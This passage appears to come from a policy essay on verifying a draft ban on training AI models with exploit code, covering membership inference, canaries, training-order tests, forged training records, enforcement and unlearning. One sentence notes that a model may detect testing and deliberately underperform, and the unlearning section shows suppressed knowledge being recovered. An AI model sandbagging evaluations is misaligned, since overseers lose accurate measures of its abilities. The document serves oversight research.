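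Half of the candidate texts in this experiment were training texts, yet 287 of the 1,000 most strongly flagged as training texts were not. If only one candidate in 100 had been a training text, flags based on equally strong evidence would have been correct about 2.4 per cent of the time.

Tests on larger models give similar results. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 methods on OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, in sizes from 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The best methods averaged an AUC of 0.68. They include one of the oldest and simplest, which adjusts the loss for how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. The more effective methods averaged 0.59 on Python code and 0.64 on Java. Collections of mathematics exercises were much easier to detect, with averages of up to 0.90. Nobody knows yet whether a curated set of exploits would behave more like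 the exercises or like ordinary code.

Earlier studies had reported better results, partly because of how they chose their texts. One widely used benchmark, WikiMIA, compared Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023, so a program could tell the two apart by the events they mentioned, without using the model. Shi and colleagues matched their texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. They also removed texts outside the training data that overlapped heavily with it. A simple word-counting program could then do no better than guess. When they used unmatched texts instead, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, with some rising and others falling.

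Fine-tuning leaves clearer traces. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) identified 66.3 per cent of the training texts of a fine-tuned GPT-2 at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the previous best method. Their test focuses on tokens that the model predicts wrongly, because the model still gives the correct token an unusually high probability if it was trained on the text.

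This could help enforce the draft's limit on later stages, if the result holds for much larger models. Suppose a verifier tests 10,000 known exploits and the developer fine-tuned on 50 of them. At these rates, the test would flag about 33 of the 50 and about 100 others. That could justify a demand for the fine-tuning data, but about three out of four flagged exploits would be false positives.

### The unknown false-alarm rate

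In a real investigation, the verifier wouldn't even know the false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues define it as

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr\big[\,T(f, x) \in S \;\big|\; f \text{ trained on } D \setminus \{x\}\,\big]$$

where $T$ is the test score, $S$ the range of scores that leads to an accusation, and $D \setminus \{x\}$ the training data without the disputed text. Measuring it would mean training the model again without $x$, probably many times. An outsider has neither the data nor the money for that, and testing the existing model on other texts answers a different question.

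Near-copies cause further false alarms. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine an auditor who presents a membership inference test to a judge. The accused company responds by showing that the test also flags similar items the company never used. This defence is weaker against a ban on exploit code, since a working near-copy is also forbidden, but stronger if the near-copy is a harmless fragment quoted in a news article.

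### Testing a whole collection

Dataset inference combines many weak signals. The verifier compares the model's scores on $n$ texts from a suspect collection with its scores on $n$ similar texts that the developer could not have had. If the average scores differ by $d$ standard deviations, the strength of the evidence is roughly

$$z \approx d\sqrt{n/2}$$

An AUC of 0.6 corresponds to a $d$ of about 0.36 if the scores follow a bell curve. With 100 texts in each group, $z$ is about 2.5, and chance would produce a difference at least this large about 6 times in 1,000. With 1,000 texts in each group, $z$ is about 8, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

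The calculation assumes that nothing else distinguishes the two groups. Researchers have proposed comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts, but Zhang and colleagues object that the final version is usually more polished. Publication also affects the rest of the web. A model that never trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to a name the author had rejected, because so many other pages mention it.

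The curator of an exploit archive could avoid the first problem by randomly splitting new exploits in half and publishing only one half. If a model later did better on the published half, the verifier could conclude that exploits from the archive had probably reached the model's training data, perhaps through copies on other sites, but couldn't tell how many. This method doesn't work for an archive that is already entirely public, because there is no unpublished half to compare.

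### Planted markers

A planted marker, or canary, is a random string that someone adds to a text before publishing it. The verifier later ranks all the strings that could have been chosen by the model's loss on each. If the model never trained on the marker, the real string is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it comes among the lowest $k$ is at most

$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

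where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible strings. With a million possibilities, a false alarm in the lowest 1,000 has a chance of at most 0.1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues consider this sound evidence, provided that the choice was truly random and the marker didn't influence other pages.

A regulator could work with public archives to add markers to exploits for flaws that already have patches. It should put each marker inside the working code, for example as a variable name, because a developer's filter might delete the exploit but leave a comment next to it. Evidence that a model had memorized a marker would show that it had trained on at least part of the marked passage. If a test found no such evidence, the developer could have excluded the file, renamed the variables, or used the file once without the model memorizing the marker. The method can't detect training on exploits that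 developers collected before anyone marked them.

### Traces of the training order

If the developer has supplied a record that the verifier doubts, the final model can provide a partial check. The memorisation tests described earlier need checkpoints, but Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, need only the order of the training texts and answers from the model. Models remember recent texts slightly better than earlier ones, so the test calculates

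$$\rho\big(\log p(x_i),\; t_i\big)$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability the model gives to text $x_i$, $t_i$ is the text's position in training, and $\rho$ measures how closely the two rankings agree. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should show no correlation beyond chance, whatever the texts are about. This gives the test an exact false-alarm rate.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models, which had 1 billion to 12 billion weights and were trained on 300 billion to 4 trillion tokens. The correlations were tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but became clear over many texts. In all but six cases, chance would have produced such a strong match at most once in 100 million tries. One original OLMo model still showed traces of its first pass through the data after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens.

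The test also exposed an error in the public documentation of a widely used Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. The model was listed as trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but its behaviour matched the order of the data in the version with duplicates. A match this strong would occur by chance with a probability of $10^{-60}$.

This test could help check compliance with the exploit ban by revealing that a model was built from an undeclared earlier one. Suppose a developer claims to have started from random weights but actually fine-tuned a model whose maker had trained it on exploits. If the verifier has the older model's training order, it can look for traces of that order in the new model. However, a match with the declared order doesn't rule out additional data, as Liu and Sharma point out, so a developer could add exploit files to a genuine run and still pass.

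### The same weights from different data

A developer accused of training on a file might want to use the model's weights to prove that it didn't. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this is impossible. They studied how a company could prove that its model had "forgotten" someone's data, and found that different datasets can lead to practically the same weights.

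Their argument starts from the fact that a training step averages the updates from all the items in a batch. Let $\hat g$ be this average, $\mu$ the average over the whole source of data, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the updates from single items, and $b$ the batch size. Then

$$\Pr\big[\lVert \hat g - \mu \rVert \ge \epsilon\big] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\epsilon^2}$$

Large batches from the same source produce similar updates. If the updates from two batches are both within $\epsilon$ of the mean update $\mu$, they are within $2\epsilon$ of each other, and a verifier that tolerates that difference can't tell which batch the developer used. The developer can keep the real checkpoints, replace every batch that contained a forbidden file, and present the forged history. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* describes how a company could use such a history to rebut an accusation based on membership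 inference.

The batches may have to be very large. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a batch of a million items misses the target at most 1 per cent of the time. With 512 items, as in the smaller Olmo 3 model's pre-training, the formula gives no guarantee. Thudi and colleagues also tried a forgery on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They sampled many batches without a chosen image and kept the one whose update came closest to the original update. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by only about $10^{-6}$.

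In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors in forgeries of this kind with those caused by ordinary hardware variations. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who repeated the training steps would notice them. An exact forgery may exist in theory, but they suspect that finding one made of valid data is computationally infeasible.

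A commitment to the data, order and settings before training removes some of the argument's premises:

| Premise | Effect of an early commitment |
|---|---|
| Each step averages over a batch | None |
| The real and replacement data come from the same source | None |
| The developer can choose the batch size and keep looking for replacements | Removed |
| The developer can choose replacements after seeing the real checkpoints | Removed, unless it trained secretly before committing |
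| The verifier tolerates small errors | None, but exact repetition would remove it |

Choi and colleagues require the training data to determine the random seed, so replacing even one file would change the seed. This makes secret training beforehand much less useful. The verifier must still repeat some of the training to confirm that the developer used the committed data.

The requirement for a common source also matters for exploit code. Ordinary files could probably replace a few exploits in a large batch without changing the average much. A fine-tuning batch of only exploits would be much harder to imitate with unrelated text such as recipes. But a verifier that has only the final weights can't repeat any training steps, so it can't detect even a crude forgery. An honest developer also can't use the weights to prove that it never used a particular exploit.

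### Unexpected skill as evidence

Verifiers can also test a model's abilities. Scher suggests looking for unexplained gains, especially where inspectors can see little of the training process. He says the results can only indicate "a need for further investigation", because researchers can't reliably predict how data, computing and algorithms will affect a model's abilities.

Suppose 10 per cent of developers violate the exploit ban, and 60 per cent of their models score above a certain mark on a hacking test. If 30 per cent of compliant models also score above that mark, a high score raises the probability of a violation only from 10 to about 18 per cent. Many compliant models could well score that high, since much of the skill seems to come from general coding ability.

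A more specific test would compare how often a model exploits old and new flaws. If it exploits 80 per cent of flaws with published exploits but only 20 per cent of equally difficult flaws disclosed after its training ended, it may have memorised the published code. But newer flaws may differ in other ways, a problem that misled early studies of membership inference. The model could also have learned about the older flaws from articles and patches, which the draft allows as training data.

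A low score doesn't prove that the developer kept exploit files out of the training data either. The files may have had little effect, or the model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability. Scher notes that evaluators lack reliable methods for testing models that do this.

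## What follows from a failed or inconclusive check

A failed test is not enough for a legal finding, because the likelihood that a failing developer broke the rule depends partly on how close compliant developers are to the limit. Suppose a verifier samples 10 million token positions and fails any corpus with 13 or more hits, as in the test described earlier for the draft ban's limit of one token per million. Suppose also that one developer in 20 trains on twice the permitted amount. If all the others are at half the limit, about 96 per cent of the developers that fail have broken the rule. If the others are exactly at the limit, only about 19 per cent of those that fail have broken it.

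Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, while criminal courts require far more certainty. The same 13 hits could therefore justify a fine in one industry but only a second, larger sample in another. A regulator must also decide how much the developer is to blame, which depends on the kind of failure the verifier found.

### Four kinds of failure

A single exploit file in a web corpus is very weak evidence of fault. The same file is more suspicious in a small fine-tuning set, because somebody probably chose to include it.

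A material breach is one serious enough to defeat the rule's purpose, such as 40 million tokens of exploit code in the smaller Olmo 3 model's pre-training, almost seven times the limit. It shows that the developer's controls failed. The cause could be carelessness or intent, and the training record can help to show which. If the developer used most of its web data once but an exploit archive twelve times, it probably wanted the model to learn from the archive.

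A false record is evidence about the developer's honesty, whatever the data contained. Some mismatches have innocent causes, such as a faulty chip. It is much harder to explain why an exploit archive is included in an early commitment but missing from the files the developer later hands over.

The penalty for forgery has to be higher than the penalty for the breach it hides. Suppose a developer discovers that it has exceeded the limit and would be fined €10 million for admitting it. If the verifier catches 60 per cent of forged records and the fine for forgery is also €10 million, forging the record costs only €6 million on average. The fine for forgery would have to exceed €16.7 million to make admitting the breach cheaper.

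A refusal to cooperate reveals nothing directly about the data. The law has to decide what it means.

### Who has to prove what

In disputes over training data, the usual rule that the accuser must prove the accusation would reward developers that keep no records, because developers hold nearly all the evidence and outsiders can learn little from the finished model. Shavit's comparison with financial audits applies here, since an auditor can object to being denied access to the books without first proving fraud.

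Baker and colleagues describe two ways an agreement could deal with a developer that refuses a verifier's request. The verifier could presume that the developer has broken the underlying rule, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make refusal itself a procedural violation. The second option is easier to apply because the regulator has to show only that it made a lawful request and that the developer didn't comply by the deadline. EU law already allows fines for ignoring some of the Commission's requests. But if the fine for refusing is lower than the fine for the worst violation it could hide, a guilty developer will refuse.

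A penalty for refusing to cooperate makes the technical checks workable. Re-execution, sampling and zero-knowledge proofs all need the developer to supply files or run programs, and without a penalty only honest developers would take part.

Some refusals are reasonable, though. A verifier might demand source code it doesn't need, or a data protection law might forbid the developer to hand over personal data. The New York Times case shows how hard it can be to establish who obstructed a search. The law should therefore list what the verifier may request, and an independent body should settle disputes quickly. A presumption of guilt fits badly with criminal law, so it is better suited to licences, civil fines and treaties.

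A sensible division of the burden of proof would require the developer to prove that its record is authentic and complete, and the regulator to prove any violation it finds in that record. The developer would not have to prove that every file in a corpus of billions was harmless.

### Choosing a threshold

The number of hits that counts as a failure determines who bears the cost of bad luck. For the same sample of 10 million positions, the options look like this:

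| Hits needed to fail | Developer exactly at the limit fails | Developer at twice the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 1% |
| 13 | 21% | 4% |
| 16 | 5% | 16% |
| 19 | 0.7% | 38% |

A larger sample reduces both errors. With 100 million positions and a threshold of 130 hits, a developer at the limit would fail about 0.2 per cent of the time, and one at twice the limit would almost never pass. At the price used earlier, having an AI model read the passages would cost about $27,000, not counting the laboratory's work.

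More sampling doesn't help regulators choose the legal limit. With a limit of zero, many developers would break the law by accident, and regulators would have to choose which of them to punish. The draft's pre-training limit protects honest developers, but it also lets a dishonest one use its whole allowance for carefully chosen exploits.

Lawmakers could apply the limit only to exploit code that a developer includes by accident, and forbid any that it includes knowingly. This would be fairer, but the regulator would have to prove that the developer knew, probably from internal messages or from how the developer selected its data. The draft ban relies on its two numerical limits instead, so some deliberate use in pre-training will go unpunished.

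### A safe harbour for documented filtering

Even a careful developer can exceed the limit. Suppose the web data for a training run the size of the smaller Olmo 3 model's contains 80 million tokens of exploit code, and an approved filter removes 90 per cent of that code. The remaining 8 million tokens exceed the limit of 5.9 million. A safe harbour would protect the developer from fines if it had run the filter on all its data, recorded the results, and not known about the remaining exploits.

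Developers would then know what they had to do before they started an expensive run. The check would also be simple, because a verifier could run the same filter on a random sample and compare the results with the record. Developers would also have a reason to keep good records, which help with every other check.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that a developer can find out what an approved filter misses and rewrite its exploits to get past it, as Montaruli and colleagues did with malicious packages. A safe harbour could also discourage careful searching, because a developer that runs a second, better filter might find exploits the approved one missed and would then lose its protection because it knows about them.

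A narrow safe harbour for pre-training seems worthwhile. It should protect developers from fines but still require them to fix the problem, and they should keep that protection if they report and remove what a better filter finds. There is little reason to extend it to fine-tuning data, which is usually small enough to check in full.

### Responses to ambiguous findings

Many checks will end without a clear answer. Baker and colleagues list five increasingly severe responses for such cases.

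When a check fails or is inconclusive, the verifier asks the developer to explain. If one training segment doesn't match its record, for example, the developer might produce a log showing that a chip failed that day. Studies of arms control have found that permanent commissions of experts are useful for settling such questions.

In a focused investigation, the verifier examines the suspicious part more closely than it could examine everything. For example, replaying 20 per cent of the steps in a stage instead of 1 per cent raises the chance of catching at least one of ten bad steps from about 10 per cent to about 89 per cent. These investigations are also expensive for the developer, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order.

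A failed or inconclusive check could lead to more intrusive ones. A test that normally reports only pass or fail could reveal more, although Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes might leak an algorithm or some of the data. People, starting with the developer's own employees, could then inspect the declarations directly. As a last resort, the verifier would read the code itself, and the developer would lose the confidentiality that the earlier methods protect.

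**Pausing clusters.** In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the developer switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, pausing 100,000 chips would cost about $4.8 million a day. A pause stops further training on the declared clusters but doesn't affect a model that is already finished. For the exploit ban, delaying the model's release would often be cheaper and more useful.

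**Partial penalties** are meant for developers that split a serious violation into several ambiguous ones. Suppose each of ten incidents has a 30 per cent probability of being a real violation. A regulator that acts only above 50 per cent would never impose a fine. If it imposed 30 per cent of the full fine each time, the developer would pay three full fines in total. But an innocent developer with ten unexplained anomalies would pay the same. States could accept that risk in a treaty, but a domestic court probably wouldn't allow a fine for conduct that is unlikely to have happened.

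### Orders to delete data and models

If a regulator establishes a violation and only imposes a fine, the developer keeps the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has therefore ordered some companies to delete models as well as data.

Everalbum used photos that customers stored in its app, Ever, to develop face recognition. It settled with the FTC in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this an "important course correction", according to Harvard's JOLT Digest. Earlier settlements had fined Google $170 million and Facebook $5 billion but let both companies keep what they had built.

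In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. According to the FTC (2022), the companies had to destroy any "affected work product" built with the data, and the data itself unless they later obtained consent. They also paid a $1.5 million penalty, according to the US Department of Justice.

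Law360 reports that deletion became a common remedy under former FTC chair Lina Khan, including in settlements with Amazon and General Motors, but that the agency may now be moving away from it. In March 2026, the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which it accused of giving nearly three million users' photos to another company, Clarifai, without telling the users. The settlement required no deletion, but The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the photos, and said it had also deleted the face recognition models it had trained on them. The FTC hasn't abandoned data deletion altogether. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a recent final order that gives an education technology company 90 days to delete data.

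Private lawsuits can also end with a duty to destroy files. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for downloading their books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the downloaded files and every copy made from them, but it may keep scanned copies of the same books.

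| Case | Data to destroy | Models to destroy | Deadline | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum | Photos and videos from deactivated accounts; facial data without consent | All those developed with users' biometric data | 30 days for photos and videos, 90 days for the rest | Statement sworn under penalty of perjury |
| WW and Kurbo | Children's data without parental consent | All those developed with children's data from the app | 90 days for models | Statement sworn under penalty of perjury |
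| *Bartz* | Pirated books and copies made from them | None | 30 days after final judgment | Written certification to the authors' lawyers |

Anthropic also stated in the agreement that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any of its commercially released language models. That statement doesn't cover models it used only internally. When one author asked for AI models to be deleted, the US District Court for the Northern District of California replied in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) that this went beyond the settlement. Several appeals followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

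The FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" would be too severe for the exploit ban, because one stray file could force a developer to delete a model that cost $100 million to train. A better rule would reserve deletion for material breaches and forged records.

### Checking that the developer obeyed

The FTC's order lets it check Everalbum's sworn statement in some ways, such as demanding records within ten days and interviewing employees who agree to talk. But the order includes no technical test for finding a model that the company secretly kept, so the FTC has to rely mainly on the threat of prosecution and on employees who might report a lie.

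The *Bartz* agreement would be difficult to check by searching for text. The scans Anthropic is allowed to keep contain the same words as the pirated files it must destroy, so a verifier would need to know where each file came from. If Anthropic had copied a pirated book and labelled the copy as a scan, finding the book's text on its computers would not show that the copy was pirated.

A developer could instead retrain its model without the forbidden data. At $2 per chip-hour, repeating the larger Olmo 3 model's pre-training would cost about $2 million. If the developer first used the forbidden files five-sevenths of the way through a run, it could return to the last checkpoint before that point and repeat only the remaining two-sevenths. A developer that hadn't kept its checkpoints would have to repeat the whole run.

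To check the new model, the verifier again needs an authentic record to confirm that the new training data was clean. The record must also be complete, because the developer could have started from the old weights or trained the new model on the old one's answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test for traces of an earlier training sequence could help to detect reused weights. But the test requires the old training texts and their sequence, so a court order to destroy all the data immediately could also destroy evidence needed to check the remedy. A court could require a sealed copy to be kept until the check is over.

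### Can a model unlearn its training data?

Machine unlearning is a remedy intended to take less computing than full retraining. It aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. *Machine Unlearning* (Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing the data into parts, training a model on each part and combining the models' answers. To remove a file, the developer retrains only the model that used it. With 20 equal parts, this takes about a twentieth of the computing needed to retrain them all. The removal is exact, but each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which makes the method unattractive for leading language models.

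Most methods for language models adjust the finished weights instead. A simple version raises the loss on the text to forget while keeping it low on other text:

$$W' = W + \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(W) - \eta\lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{keep}}(W)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method protects the model's other abilities. After enough steps, the model may fail every question about the forgotten subject, but it may have learned only to avoid giving the answers, while the information remains in its weights.

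Several experiments from 2024 suggest this happens often. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned "unlearned" models on some of the facts they were meant to forget, then asked about other forgotten facts that couldn't be worked out from these. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Jakub Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on just ten unrelated examples and restored most of the dangerous abilities that one leading method had suppressed.

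Unlearned knowledge can sometimes be recovered without further training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues rounded the weights of unlearned models to 4 bits each, a common way to make models smaller. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained an average of 21 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83 per cent after it. These methods change the weights only slightly, so many weights can round to the same values as they would have before the unlearning.

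A regulator that accepts unlearning as a remedy should therefore at least test the model after fine-tuning it and after rounding its weights. Passing those tests would show that the known ways of recovering the knowledge had failed, but a better one could appear later. Passing also wouldn't show that the developer had removed the influence of particular files. Thudi and colleagues argued that different datasets can produce practically the same weights, so the developer still has to prove how it arrived at them.
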